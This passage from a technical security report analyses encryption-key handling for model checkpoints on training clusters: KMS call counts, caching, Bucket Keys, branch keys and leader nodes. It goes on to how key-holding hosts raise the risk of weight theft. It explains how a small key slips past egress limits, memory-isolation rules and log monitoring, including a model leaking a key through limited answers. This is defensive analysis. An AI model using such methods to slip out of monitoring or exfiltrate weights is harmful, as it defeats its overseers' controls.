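| Data keys in the checkpoint | No cache | One cache per process | One cache per host |
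|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (one per file) | 200,000 calls | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 32 (one per saving process) | 200,000 calls | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 (one per saving node) | 200,000 calls | 4,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 200,000 calls | 4,000 | 500 |

If every file has its own key, even a host cache saves no requests. The eight processes on a host read different parts of the model, so the host needs 400 different keys, none of which is already cached. The duplicate requests come from the other 124 copies of the model, which are on other hosts. A host cache therefore helps only if the checkpoint is written so that files share keys.

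Before the next restart, the operator can find out which row applies by running a script that counts the distinct wrapped keys in the file headers. This works because the wrapped keys are identical when the SDK reuses a data key. After the restart, the operator can check the Decrypt entries in the KMS log to see whether the caches worked.

Most of the saving comes from sharing a key between files. In an AWS custom key store, sharing cuts the number of calls from 200,000 to 4,000 and the minimum time from 111 seconds to 2.2 seconds. Adding a host cache reduces the time to 0.3 seconds, but that improvement hardly justifies building a service. The host cache is more useful with an external key on Google Cloud, which is limited to 100 operations a second, because it cuts the time from 40 seconds to 5 seconds.

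Making fewer calls also reduces the chance that a restart includes a slow one. In the earlier example, where one call in 1,000 is slow, going from 4,000 calls to 500 cuts that chance from 98% to 39%.

Every host starts a cold restart without a key, so if every host has to decrypt something, a local cache can't reduce the restart below 500 calls. On the standard AWS service in its largest regions, even 4,000 calls take 0.04 seconds, so a laboratory there with one key per checkpoint has no performance reason to cache. AWS also advises against using a data-key cache if a higher quota solves the problem.

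### Where caching saves calls

Caching helps when many files share a key, and also when a loader reads one file in pieces. If a custom loader fetches its 31 GB shard in 16 MB ranges and decrypts each range separately without a cache, each process calls the KMS about 1,950 times. The cluster then makes 7.8 million calls, as many as S3 would make for the same reads under server-side encryption. If each process caches the key, the cluster makes 4,000 calls, one per process. A loader that opens the shard once and decrypts it from beginning to end needs only one call even without a cache.

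A host cache can also help when processes restart but the machines keep running, because a separate service on the host keeps the key after a training process exits and loses its own cache. Suppose a job crashes during loading and restarts five times on the same hosts. With one key per checkpoint, the six attempts cause 24,000 calls with process caches, but 500 with host caches that keep their entries throughout. If the scheduler replaces one failed node, the new node adds one call.

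This works only if cache entries last until the job restarts. On Lablup's cluster, the automatic restart came a median of 11 minutes after a failure, so an entry with the ten-minute maximum age in AWS's example would have expired. A maximum age of an hour would usually be long enough for the next attempt, but it also leaves a usable key on the host for longer.

A surviving cache is less useful after an ordinary failure in the middle of training. The example cluster has a failure every two days on average. If it saves a checkpoint every hour under a new data key, it saves about 48 checkpoints between failures and resumes from the latest, which the key cached at the previous restart cannot decrypt. Surviving caches are most useful when hosts load the same checkpoint repeatedly, as in evaluation jobs or on servers that run a finished model.

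Cached keys can also let a program keep working during an outage. Thales' *Key Caching* describes a Java library whose clients can keep encrypting and decrypting with cached keys when they cannot reach the key server. A training job would benefit only if every host already had the right key. If a replacement host started with an empty cache during the outage, it could not decrypt its part of the checkpoint, and the other 499 hosts would have to wait.

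## Sharing intermediate keys and reading through leader nodes

A restarted host has an empty cache, so even with local caching the example cluster still makes at least 500 KMS calls, or 200,000 if every file has its own data key. Two AWS features reduce the number further by putting an intermediate key between the root key and the data keys. The KMS unwraps the intermediate key, and the software that receives it can then produce or unwrap many data keys without another KMS call. S3 Bucket Keys do this inside the storage service, and the Hierarchical keyring does it on the client. A cluster can also have a few leader nodes read and decrypt the checkpoint for the others.

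### S3 Bucket Keys

S3 normally calls the KMS on every request for a checkpoint encrypted under a KMS key. For one restart with 16 MB ranges, that came to 7.8 million calls. If the operator turns on Bucket Keys, the KMS generates a bucket-level key, and S3 keeps a plaintext copy for a limited time, using it to create a separate data key for each new object without calling the KMS.

Someone may load a checkpoint months after S3 has discarded the readable bucket-level key. AWS re:Post's *decrypt objects that have been encrypted with a short-living bucket key*, an expert's answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, explains that S3 can still decrypt the checkpoint because it keeps every bucket-level key in the bucket in wrapped form. On the first read, S3 has the KMS unwrap the key, derives the object's data key from it, and decrypts the object. It keeps the readable bucket-level key for a while,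 so further reads of objects under the same key need no KMS call.

As with any server-side encryption on AWS, the KMS returns the readable key to S3, so the training hosts never receive it.

S3 fetches the bucket-level key separately for each requester, so that the KMS checks and logs each requester's access at least once. AWS counts callers as different requesters if they use different accounts or roles, or the same role with different scoping policies, which narrow what a session may do. Thousands of machines can therefore count as one requester. Hosts usually take on a role through temporary sessions, and S3 used to fetch a new key for every session, so 500 hosts with one role could cause 500 fetches. According to AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, all sessions with the same role and an identical scoping policy now share a key. If a scheduler gives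 each of the 500 hosts its own policy that limits it to its own shards, the cluster counts as 500 requesters, but this still results in very few calls compared with 7.8 million.

### What "up to 99 percent" depends on

AWS advertises savings of up to 99% on KMS request costs, but the actual saving depends on the number of requesters, the pattern of their requests and the age of the objects they read. In some customers' analytics workloads, the S3 team saw the reduction in KMS requests rise from 55% to as much as 99% after sessions began to share keys. Pomelo, one of the customers AWS quotes, cut its KMS request costs by 95% with Bucket Keys. Another, the US financial regulator FINRA, already used Bucket Keys and saw its KMS costs fall by up to 50% after the key-sharing change.

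On the example cluster, a 99% reduction cuts the 65,000 calls a second to about 650, while a 55% reduction leaves about 29,000, which is over the default quota everywhere except in AWS's three largest regions.

A restart should be close to the best case, because all the hosts can use one role and the cluster both writes the files and reads them back within a few minutes. A handful of KMS calls could be enough, but AWS says only that S3 fetches a key "at least once per requester" and keeps it for a limited time. The operator should count the Decrypt entries in the KMS log after a test restart before relying on a number.

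Objects written at different times have different bucket-level keys, so an evaluation job that tests one checkpoint from every day of the past year probably needs about 365 keys unwrapped. The saving is still large because each key works for all the range reads of its checkpoint.

### Turning Bucket Keys on

Bucket Keys need no change to the training code, and they work with root keys in custom key stores, where the 7.8 million calls would have taken 72 minutes. However, they apply only to new objects and do not work with S3's option for two layers of encryption. Any policy on the root key that names individual objects needs rewriting first, because the KMS now receives only the bucket's name.

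An operator can convert an existing object to use a Bucket Key by copying it over itself. AWS warns that the copy gets a new modification date, which resets the object's age for any rule that moves old objects to cheaper storage. Objects over 5 GB, such as the 31 GB shards here, also require a multipart copy. AWS advises letting data age out if it is read only briefly after creation, as most training checkpoints are. Re-encryption makes more sense for finished model weights that servers will load for years. A response header on each download shows whether the object uses a Bucket Key, so a script can check a checkpoint before the cluster depends on it.

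S3 Express One Zone, a faster storage class that AWS suggests for checkpoints, always uses Bucket Keys for reads and writes, which avoids the burst of one KMS call per range. However, AWS says S3 calls the KMS for every copy request between an ordinary bucket and an Express bucket, so copying the 1 TB checkpoint in 100 MB parts would cause about 10,000 calls. This happens once per checkpoint, not for each model copy. Each Express bucket can also use only one customer-managed root key over its lifetime, so a laboratory that wants separate root keys for its training runs needs separate buckets.

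### The Hierarchical keyring

With client-side encryption, the training host has to do what S3 does with a Bucket Key. The AWS Encryption SDK's Hierarchical keyring uses an intermediate key called a branch key. The KMS generates it with the GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext call, so whoever sets it up never handles the plaintext key. The wrapped key goes into a DynamoDB database table that AWS calls the key store.

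When a process loads an encrypted file, AWS describes these steps:

1. The keyring reads the wrapped data key from the file, along with the version of the branch key that protects it and a 16-byte random value, the salt.
2. It looks for that version of the branch key in the process's own cache.
3. If the branch key is missing, the keyring fetches the wrapped copy from DynamoDB, has the KMS unwrap it, and caches the result.
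4. The keyring combines the branch key and the salt to recompute the wrapping key, and unwraps the data key with it.

For the next file under the same branch key, the keyring skips step 3. Saving reverses these steps, except that the process generates each data key itself and picks a new salt for it. In AWS's example, 10,000 encryptions within a 15-minute cache limit take one KMS call instead of 10,000.

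AWS specifies the calculation as

$$K_w = \text{KDF}(B,\ \text{salt},\ \text{label})$$

$$(C, T) = \text{AES-GCM}(K_w,\ IV,\ A,\ D)$$

B is the branch key, and the label is the fixed text `aws-kms-hierarchy`. The key derivation function KDF runs HMAC-SHA-256 in counter mode to produce the 32-byte wrapping key K_w. The second line encrypts the data key D with AES-256 in GCM mode, using a random 12-byte IV, and produces the encrypted data key C and a 16-byte tag T. The associated data A contains the label, the branch key's identifier and version, and the encryption context.

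This is nearly the method the KMS uses with a root key, but it works one level down in the key hierarchy and runs on the training host. It avoids the same problem with random IVs. A wrapped key still fails to unwrap if the labels in the context don't match, but the host now makes that check instead of the KMS.

### Calls from a fleet with branch keys

The number of KMS calls for one load is

$$\text{KMS calls} = \text{clients} \times \text{branch-key versions} \times \text{fetches per version}$$

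A client here is a process with its own cache. On the example cluster, reading a checkpoint under one branch-key version takes 4,000 calls, because each process starts with an empty cache and makes one call. If each process reads a single file, an ordinary keyring also makes 4,000 calls, so the Hierarchical keyring saves no calls. If each process reads 50 files with separate data keys, the Hierarchical keyring reduces 200,000 calls to 4,000. A data-key cache can achieve the same reduction only if the writer reused data keys across files, which the Hierarchical keyring doesn't require.

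The last factor depends on the cache limit. AWS's code examples set it to 600 seconds, so during a 12-minute load, a process that is still opening files when the limit expires has to fetch the branch key again, which brings the total to 8,000. The middle factor is normally one, but it is two for a job that reads checkpoints from before and after a rotation of the branch key, because the job needs both versions.

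Several details of the software can undo the saving:

- By default, each new keyring object creates its own cache. A loader that builds a new keyring for every file makes 50 calls per process, and the cluster is back to 200,000.
- The "Shared cache" option lets several keyrings in one program use the same memory. Despite the name, it shares nothing between processes or hosts.
- In Python, the keyring does not support multiple threads. A Python loader that wants to decrypt several files at once therefore needs several processes, each with its own cache and its own KMS call.

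The keyring is available for Java, .NET, Python, Rust and Go, so it covers the languages in which the SDK has no data-key cache. An operator could reduce the number of calls below 4,000 by running the keyring in one service per host that unwraps data keys for the host's eight training processes. That would take 500 calls, however many data keys the checkpoint has. AWS does not supply such a service.

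The main drawback is the dependence on a database, which is why NICE Actimize avoided the keyring. A cold host needs both DynamoDB and the KMS before it can decrypt anything, and in a restart all 4,000 processes read the same entry within seconds. The table also holds the only wrapped copy of each branch key. With ordinary envelope encryption, the wrapped data key is stored beside the checkpoint and lasts as long as the checkpoint does. With the keyring, if somebody deletes the table and there is no backup, every checkpoint that depends on its branch keys becomes undecryptable, even though the files and the root key are intact.

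AWS gives two conflicting descriptions of the table. Its blog post on the NICE Actimize case describes a shared cache from which later machines get a branch key without calling the KMS. According to the SDK's documentation, every client calls the KMS when its own cache is empty. The documentation must be right, because otherwise the table would have to hold unencrypted keys. Anyone who planned capacity from the blog post would allow for one KMS call for the whole cluster, but the cluster would make 4,000.

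### Reading through leader nodes

Leader nodes remove the duplicate key requests and reads that the 125 copies of the model cause. In AWS's design, the four nodes that hold one copy of the model read the 1 TB checkpoint from storage, then broadcast it to the other 496 nodes over the cluster's internal network using NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between accelerators. Each accelerator receives only the shard it needs.

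To finish in two minutes, the storage system must supply 8.3 GB a second instead of 1,042, a 125-fold reduction. Each leader node still reads 250 GB, the same as when every node reads for itself.

If S3 decrypts the checkpoint without Bucket Keys, the KMS calls fall by the same factor:

$$\frac{1 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{16 \times 10^{6} \text{ bytes} \times 120 \text{ seconds}} \approx 520 \text{ KMS calls per second}$$

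Direct loading required about 65,000 calls a second. The total drops from 7.8 million calls to 62,500, which even a custom key store can answer in 35 seconds. With 8 MB ranges, the rate is about 1,040 calls a second, still within that store's limit of 1,800.

With client-side encryption, only the 32 processes on the leader nodes need keys. The table lists the calls for one load, assuming every file has its own data key and no cache entry expires.

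| Files per process | All nodes read, ordinary keyring | All nodes read, Hierarchical keyring | Leaders read, ordinary keyring | Leaders read, Hierarchical keyring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 32 |

The slowest key services gain most. With an external key on Google Cloud, 200,000 calls took 33 minutes and 1,600 take 16 seconds.

These figures assume that every copy of the model needs the whole checkpoint. If the training software spreads the optimizer state across the copies, only the 200 GB of weights are duplicated. Leader nodes then reduce storage traffic about 26-fold, from roughly 26 TB to 1 TB. Unless the leaders also read the optimizer state and send it on, the number of client-side key calls may hardly fall, because every process still has to decrypt its own piece.

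AWS's sample code doesn't match its description. It picks the first eight of every 32 processes as readers, which makes 125 leader nodes instead of four. It then has the first process in each copy broadcast its parameters to the other 31, although each of them needs a different shard. To get the savings above, the 32 processes of a single copy should read the checkpoint, and each should broadcast its shard to the 124 processes that hold the same shard in the other copies.

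### When broadcasting is faster

AWS says the two-minute load is consistently achievable with leader nodes, but bases this on a calculation rather than a measurement. Gaffney and colleagues still provide the best measurements, which also cover smaller numbers of copies.

| Copies of the model | Every copy reads from storage | One copy reads and broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 seconds | 35 seconds |
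| 4 | 52 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 16 | 156 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 32 | 231 seconds | 47 seconds |

With two copies, broadcasting was slower than direct reading because the broadcast took longer than the duplicate read it replaced. From 2 copies to 32, loading time grew by a third with broadcasting and eightfold with direct reading. The example cluster has 125 copies, well outside this range, so the trend favours leader nodes there but can't be used to predict the loading time. AWS considers direct loading suitable for smaller clusters with checkpoints under 100 GB, if a loading time of five minutes or more is acceptable.

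Some restarts can reload from local disk, without leader nodes or intermediate keys. AWS also recommends saving a checkpoint to each machine's local disk every few minutes and to S3 less often. If the software crashes but the machines keep running, the processes can reload from those disks. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* explains that hardware on the machine encrypts local NVMe disks with keys that never leave it, so reloading from them makes no KMS calls. The hardware destroys the keys when the machine stops or terminates, and the cluster then has to reload from S3.

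### Readable weights on the network

The leaders decrypt the weights before broadcasting them, so the weights cross the cluster network unencrypted. PyTorch is the most common training framework, and its *Security Policy* warns that, for speed, its communication functions send messages without encryption or authorization checks. An eavesdropper on an unprotected network could copy the whole model during a single load without a key.

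On AWS, the hardware usually closes this gap. Many instance types automatically encrypt traffic between machines with 256-bit authenticated encryption, without slowing the network. These include AWS's main training machines, from P4d to P6 with Nvidia chips and Trn1 and Trn2 with Amazon's own. Both machines must be in the same region and in the same private network or two directly linked ones, and the traffic must not pass through an intermediary such as a load balancer. According to *Data protection*, AWS's guidance for high-performance computing, this encryption covers EFA, the fast network interface that the broadcast uses. AWS (2025) has since added a feature that enforces encryption across the paths inside a private network, so operators don't have to rely on everyone choosing the right machines.

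Elsewhere the operator may have to encrypt in software, which can be slow. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* describes such an option in SageMaker, its managed training service, and warns that it can make distributed deep-learning jobs slower and more expensive. The delay depends on how much the machines communicate, and training machines communicate constantly. AWS also notes that distributed training frameworks usually send information such as weights between machines. A cluster with an unencrypted network was therefore probably exposing its model even without leader nodes, although a broadcast sends the whole model within minutes.

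The training network also needs strict access rules, because encrypting the link does not provide the missing authorization. According to PyTorch, anyone with network access can run their own code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

With client-side encryption, the leaders could instead broadcast the encrypted files and let every node decrypt them. This keeps unencrypted weights off the network and still reduces the load on the storage system. But every node then needs the data keys, so the nodes must again make 4,000 or 200,000 KMS calls unless the leaders also send the keys.

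### Comparing the methods

The table uses the example cluster. It assumes one branch-key version that stays cached throughout the load, and S3 reads in 16 MB ranges.

| Method | KMS calls at a cold start | Where the readable key sits | What one key covers | What else must be available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Bucket Keys | At least one per requester for each bucket-level key | Inside S3, for a limited time | Objects written to the bucket during the key's short life | Nothing beyond S3 and the KMS |
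| Hierarchical keyring | 4,000 | In the memory of every process, up to the cache limit | Every file saved under one branch-key version | The DynamoDB key store |
| Leader nodes, client-side encryption | 32 with one key per process, 1,600 with 50 | On the four leader nodes | Whatever the writer encrypted under it, from one file to the whole checkpoint | The leaders and an encrypted cluster network |
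| Leader nodes, S3 decrypts | 62,500 | Inside S3, during each request | One object | The leaders and an encrypted cluster network |

A laboratory that lets S3 encrypt its checkpoints should turn on Bucket Keys first, since this one setting removes nearly all the KMS calls. After that, the main reason to use leader nodes is to load checkpoints faster, because few KMS calls are left to remove.

With client-side encryption, the order is different. Leader nodes are probably worth using in a cluster of this size because they shorten loading time, and they leave at most 1,600 calls in the 50-file case. A custom key store can handle those calls in under a second. The Hierarchical keyring would reduce them to 32, but saving less than a second does not justify making every checkpoint depend on a database. The keyring suits jobs in which many processes each open many separately encrypted files and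 no leader can read for them, such as an evaluation fleet where every machine tests a different checkpoint.

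## Which hosts hold usable keys, and why that matters

The methods that reduce KMS calls also change which machines can decrypt a checkpoint on their own. A key-holding host is a machine that has an unwrapped key in memory and can decrypt without calling the KMS. The key may be a data key, or a branch key that lets the host unwrap many data keys. A host that only has permission to call Decrypt becomes a key-holding host when its first call succeeds, and stops being one when the last copy of the key is gone from its memory.

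### Three measures of exposure

An operator can measure how many hosts hold a key at one moment, how long each host holds it, and how much ciphertext the key decrypts. The AWS Encryption SDK has settings for the last two. AWS describes the maximum age of a cached key as a limit on how long a plaintext key is exposed in memory. It also offers limits on how many messages and bytes a key encrypts, because a key that has encrypted more data exposes more if it leaks. No setting limits the number of hosts, since each process has its own cache.

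A design can do well on one measure and badly on another. With the Hierarchical keyring and a ten-minute cache limit, each host holds the branch key only briefly, but that key opens every checkpoint saved under its version. Using leader nodes reduces the number of hosts that hold keys from 500 to four, but each leader's key may still open the whole checkpoint.

### How caching enlarges the set

The average number of key-holding hosts is

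$$\text{key-holding hosts} = \text{hosts that obtain the key per hour} \times \text{hours each one keeps it}$$

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It holds for steady traffic and for bursts, provided the average covers a long enough period.

Suppose a company runs a finished model on servers that start and stop with demand, and 600 hosts load the model every hour. If each host erases the key after two minutes, an average of 20 hosts hold it at any moment, compared with 600 if each host caches it for an hour. The longer cache gives an attacker 30 times as many hosts to steal the key from without reducing calls to the KMS, which receives 600 an hour either way because each host needs the key only once.

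The formula assumes that the 600 hosts are different machines. If 200 machines each load the model three times an hour, a one-hour cache does save calls, and at most 200 hosts can hold keys.

The average is less useful for a training cluster, which loads in bursts. If the example cluster restarts every two days and caches keys for an hour, the formula gives about ten key-holding hosts, but leaving aside the hosts that save checkpoints, 500 hosts hold keys for one hour and none do for the next 47. Host-hours, the number of hosts multiplied by the time each holds the key, describe a single restart better.

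| Hosts that hold the key | Time each holds it | Host-hours per restart |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 minutes | 16.7 |
| 500 | 5 minutes | 41.7 |
| 500 | 1 hour | 500 |
| 4 leader nodes | 5 minutes | 0.33 |

Caching the key for one hour on every host produces 1,500 times as many host-hours as caching it on four leaders that erase it after five minutes, because 125 times as many hosts hold the key and each holds it 12 times as long.

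The two-minute row is a best case because it assumes that loading takes two minutes and that every host then erases the key immediately. If loading takes 12 minutes and each host needs the key throughout, the total is 100 host-hours even without a cache.

Saving checkpoints adds to the exposure. If the four nodes that write the hourly checkpoint keep each data key for ten minutes, they add 0.67 host-hours per save, or 32 between restarts. In a cluster that loads through leaders, nearly all the host-hours would come from saving. Each of those keys decrypts only one checkpoint, unless the nodes hold a branch key.

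### Brief access and lasting access

How much a short holding time helps depends on how long an attacker can read the host's memory. If the cluster loads a checkpoint at regular intervals and the attacker's access begins at a random moment, the chance of catching the key on a given host is

$$\frac{\text{length of access} + \text{holding time}}{\text{time between loads}}$$

up to a maximum of 100%. With 48 hours between loads, this gives:

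| Attacker's access to one host | Key held for 2 minutes | Key held for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy of its memory | 0.07% | 2.1% |
| 24 hours | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| 48 hours or more | 100% | 100% |

Shortening the time a host holds the key from an hour to two minutes cuts the risk from a single memory copy thirtyfold. It makes almost no difference against an intruder who stays for a day and can wait for the next restart. Giving the key to fewer hosts does help in that case. If only four of 500 nodes ever receive it, an intruder on a randomly chosen node has a 0.8% chance of being on one of those four, although an intruder who can choose will target a leader.

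### Why key-holding hosts might matter

The argument for worrying about these hosts has four premises:

1. A key-holding host can decrypt without the KMS, unlogged and even after an administrator disables the root key.
2. A key is much easier to smuggle out than the weights. The 200 GB of weights are 6.25 billion times as large as a 32-byte key, which a person could write down as 64 hexadecimal digits.
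3. Encrypted copies of the checkpoint may sit in places with weaker security than the training cluster, such as backups or replicas in another region.
4. The key may open more than the operator gave the host.

If all four premises are true, an attacker who briefly reads one host's memory can copy a 32-byte key and use it to decrypt an entire model elsewhere. The premises about the KMS and size follow from how envelope encryption works, while the other two depend on the laboratory.

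There is some evidence that copies of model weights end up where they shouldn't be. RAND's benchmark for security level SL2 allows for several untracked copies on an organisation's internal network, for instance because researchers have copied the weights to another server. It requires the organisation either to prevent such copies or to search for them regularly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists finding and correcting improper storage as a way to protect models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter.

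None of the three gives a number. A stray copy may also be unencrypted, in which case a thief needs no key. But organisations make encrypted copies on purpose, and the official 2024 advice to encrypt and archive every release adds to them. People may also guard these backups less carefully because they are encrypted.

If the ciphertext exists only in the main storage bucket, a stolen key is much less useful, because the thief also needs permission to read the bucket and a way to move 200 GB out of it.

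### The host may already have the weights

A sceptic can reply that a host running the model already has the weights in readable form, so an intruder who can read its memory can copy them without needing a key or ciphertext. On this view, the laboratory should secure its hosts and can cache keys for as long as it likes.

A data key on a compromised host adds to the damage if it opens more than the host already holds. Each training node in the example cluster holds a quarter of one model copy, made up of 50 GB of weights and 200 GB of optimizer state. If each node's part of the checkpoint had its own data key, the key would open only what the node already has. But if one data key protects the whole 1 TB checkpoint, an intruder on a single node who also has an encrypted copy can decrypt the complete model, not just the quarter in memory.

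This difference is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its many sub-networks for each token. An intruder on one node can also often reach the other three, because PyTorch's communication functions do not check who is sending messages. On a poorly segmented network, the key may save the intruder only a few more steps.

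The sceptic's reply is much weaker for a branch key. AWS says a single branch key wraps thousands or even millions of data keys. If a 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour under one version of a branch key, that version can decrypt all 2,160 checkpoints, about 2.2 PB in total, whereas each node holds only a quarter of one checkpoint.

The older checkpoints add little, because each is nearly the same as the next, but the later ones are more valuable. Suppose an intruder copies the branch key in the third week and then loses access to the cluster. If the laboratory keeps using the same version, the stolen key will open the finished model ten weeks later, provided the intruder can get the encrypted file. The intruder could not have copied those weights from any host's memory in the third week, because they did not exist yet. A laboratory that uses one branch key for several training runs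 also exposes models that this cluster never loaded.

The objection is correct when each host holds one full copy of the model and each checkpoint has its own key. For example, suppose a server runs the finished 100-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators, with 25 GB of weights on each. Its data key opens a file with the same 200 GB of weights, so an intruder with full control of the server gains no new weights from the key. The key's small size hardly helps the intruder either, because copying the weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes less than three minutes if outbound traffic is unrestricted. Shortening the cache lifetime would therefore give the laboratory very little protection against this intruder.

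Even a host that holds full copies of checkpoints can keep cached keys after deleting the weights. For example, if an evaluation machine tests a new checkpoint every ten minutes and caches each data key for an hour, at any moment it holds the weights of one checkpoint but the data keys for six.

| Host and key | Readable weights on the host | What the key opens | What the key adds |
|---|---|---|---|
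| Training node, one key per node's part | 50 GB | The same part | Smaller size only |
| Training node, one key per checkpoint | 50 GB | All 200 GB of weights | The other three quarters |
| Training node, one branch key | 50 GB | Every checkpoint under that version | Earlier and later checkpoints |
| Server with a full copy, one key per checkpoint | 200 GB | The same 200 GB | Smaller size only |
| Evaluation machine, one-hour cache | 200 GB | Six checkpoints | The previous five |

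The sceptic's reply also does not cover machines that hold keys without running the model, such as a service that unwraps keys for other hosts. At level SL3, RAND would bar any device that stores weights or encryption keys from running less-secure applications or being shared with other organisations. A small server that caches keys would therefore have to meet the same standard as a training node.

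RAND also recommends that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. Anyone who can read the memory of a key-holding host and download the ciphertext can copy the weights. Caching may therefore enlarge this group without anyone's approval.

### Stealing a key or stealing credentials

An attacker can decrypt a checkpoint by stealing either the unwrapped data key or credentials that allow calls to the KMS to unwrap it. Stolen credentials may expose more data, because a host's role often has permission to unwrap the keys to every checkpoint in a run, while a cached data key usually decrypts just one.

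A stolen data key works on any computer for as long as anyone has the ciphertext. The laboratory has much more control over stolen credentials, because the KMS logs every call, an administrator can withdraw the permission, and the credentials expire. Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to authenticate again every hour, and it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Its stated aim is to make stolen credentials useless on an attacker's own computers.

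Copied data keys also undermine rules on who may approve access. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission times out automatically. An employee who copies a data key during the approved session can still decrypt with it after the permission expires. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise operations involving the keys that protect a model, and suggest splitting the secret between them. But once the whole key is in a host's memory, one administrator of that host can copy it alone.

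An intruder who controls a training host can usually use its temporary credentials too, because the host keeps them on the same machine. If the cache is empty, the intruder can send the wrapped key to the KMS and receive the same 32-byte data key. A short cache lifetime does not prevent this, but it forces the intruder to make a call that the KMS logs. That call would be hard to spot among the hundreds or thousands of legitimate calls during a restart, but would stand out to anyone watching the log during the 47 quiet hours between restarts.

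Leader nodes therefore protect the checkpoint from an intruder on one of the other 496 nodes only if those nodes also lose their permission to call Decrypt. Otherwise, the intruder can call Decrypt from that node and obtain a usable key.

A cached key is more useful to an attacker who can read memory but cannot act as the host. For example, if someone finds an old memory dump, the credentials in it have probably expired, but the data key still works.

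Stolen credentials are usually more serious than a stolen cached key until the laboratory notices the theft, because they open more checkpoints. After that, the cached key is worse because nobody can revoke it. A cached branch key carries both risks, since it opens many checkpoints and works without the KMS.

### Keys that outlast the cache

A cache lifetime controls when the software stops using a key. The key's bytes may remain in memory longer, because freeing memory does not overwrite it. A Python program cannot reliably erase a key stored as an ordinary byte string, and the interpreter may have copied it.

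The encryption code also keeps its own copy of the key. Before encrypting or decrypting anything, AES expands a 32-byte key into 240 bytes of round keys, and the first 32 of those bytes are the key itself. The expanded bytes follow a fixed mathematical pattern, so an attacker can search a copy of memory for them without knowing where the program stored the key. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) made this technique well known, and RAND cites it as its example of recovering keys from memory chips.

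Some caches also keep keys for longer than their main setting suggests. The one-hour default in NICE Actimize's cache is only a refresh interval, although AWS presents it as a limit on exposure. The caching library the company used refreshes an entry only when a program requests it again. Without a separate expiry time, a key that no thread requests could stay in memory until the process ends.

Even if a program never writes a key to disk, the operating system or the virtualisation software can do so, in three common ways.

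When memory runs short, the operating system moves pages that programs have not used recently to disk space called swap. A key cached between uses is likely to be on one of those pages, and it may then stay on the disk until other data overwrites it. Many training clusters avoid this problem because they run without swap for speed, but the smaller machines around them may still use it.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that the operating system saves when the program fails, so engineers can find the cause. Training jobs fail often, and engineers may copy the dumps to shared storage or send them to a supplier. An ordinary dump includes the host's memory but not the accelerators' memory, where the weights are after loading. The dump can therefore contain a model's key without most of its weights, so the sceptic's reply fails here even for a server that runs a full copy of the model.

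A snapshot of a running virtual machine can include everything in its memory, including any keys. Disk-only snapshots are more common and omit the memory, but they copy any swap file or crash dump on the disk. Many virtual machines with direct access to accelerators do not support memory snapshots, so the risk of a memory snapshot capturing keys is probably greater on machines that convert checkpoint files or run a key cache.

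AWS notes that a shorter cache lifetime reduces the exposure from a dump of a program's memory. A shorter lifetime makes the dump less likely to contain a key, but it doesn't protect a key that the dump has already captured. A dump or snapshot taken within two minutes of a load can preserve the key for years, and no count of host-hours includes it.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Several laboratories and security researchers hope to protect weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, an attacker who has taken over those systems would still need a long time to get them out, and the security team would have a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in May 2025 and described them as more unusual and experimental than its other controls. In February 2026 it said that its limits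 made the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect.

Limiting output can be a strong defence against weight theft. One of RAND's options for researchers lets them run any code on the weights but caps output at 400 KB an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. At that rate, extracting 200 GB of weights would take 57 years.

An attacker can shrink the weights first. Models still work fairly well with four bits per weight, which reduces the example model to 50 GB and the time to 14 years. RAND advises setting limits as if the useful part of the weights were at most a tenth of their size in memory, which here is 20 GB and would take almost six years.

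Sending a 32-byte key at the same rate takes 0.3 seconds. The attacker doesn't need to compress the key or hurry, and could send one byte a day and finish in about a month. A system that looks for unusual amounts of traffic would not detect this.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic reasoning behind egress limits, which is that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. This is correct for a thief who starts with nothing, but one who already has the 200 GB encrypted checkpoint only has to extract the 256-bit key to use it.

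The paper argues for even tighter limits, which are possible because text compresses much better than weights. It proposes that the most capable models only answer questions from a weaker model, within a strict limit on the number of bits. If each answer carried ten bits, an attacker who controlled the answers could send a complete 256-bit key in 26 of them, so any limit tight enough to prevent this would also make the model useless.

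Physical isolation has a similar gap. Another of RAND's options is to give engineers unrestricted access to the weights in a room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out. RAND says this relies on people being able to carry out very little information in their memory or on paper. That assumption is safe for the weights, but a key of 64 hexadecimal digits fits on a small piece of paper, and a determined person could memorise it.

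Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware cap depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and they require other controls where it isn't. But under their design, transfers too large for the cap have to leave the enclave as ciphertext on physical media. Anyone who steals or copies one of those disks in transit has all the encrypted weights and needs only the key from inside the enclave to decrypt them.

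## Controlling key release, expiry and revocation

Once a 32-byte key and a copy of the encrypted checkpoint have left the laboratory, no KMS setting can bring them back, so the operator has to limit the damage beforehand. Release rules specify which hosts may receive a key, and expiry rules specify when the software on a host should discard it. After a leak, revocation stops the KMS from unwrapping the key again, and re-encryption prevents the leaked key from decrypting copies stolen later. Only the release rules constrain an attacker who controls a host, because they apply before the host has the key.

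### A five-minute cache in practice

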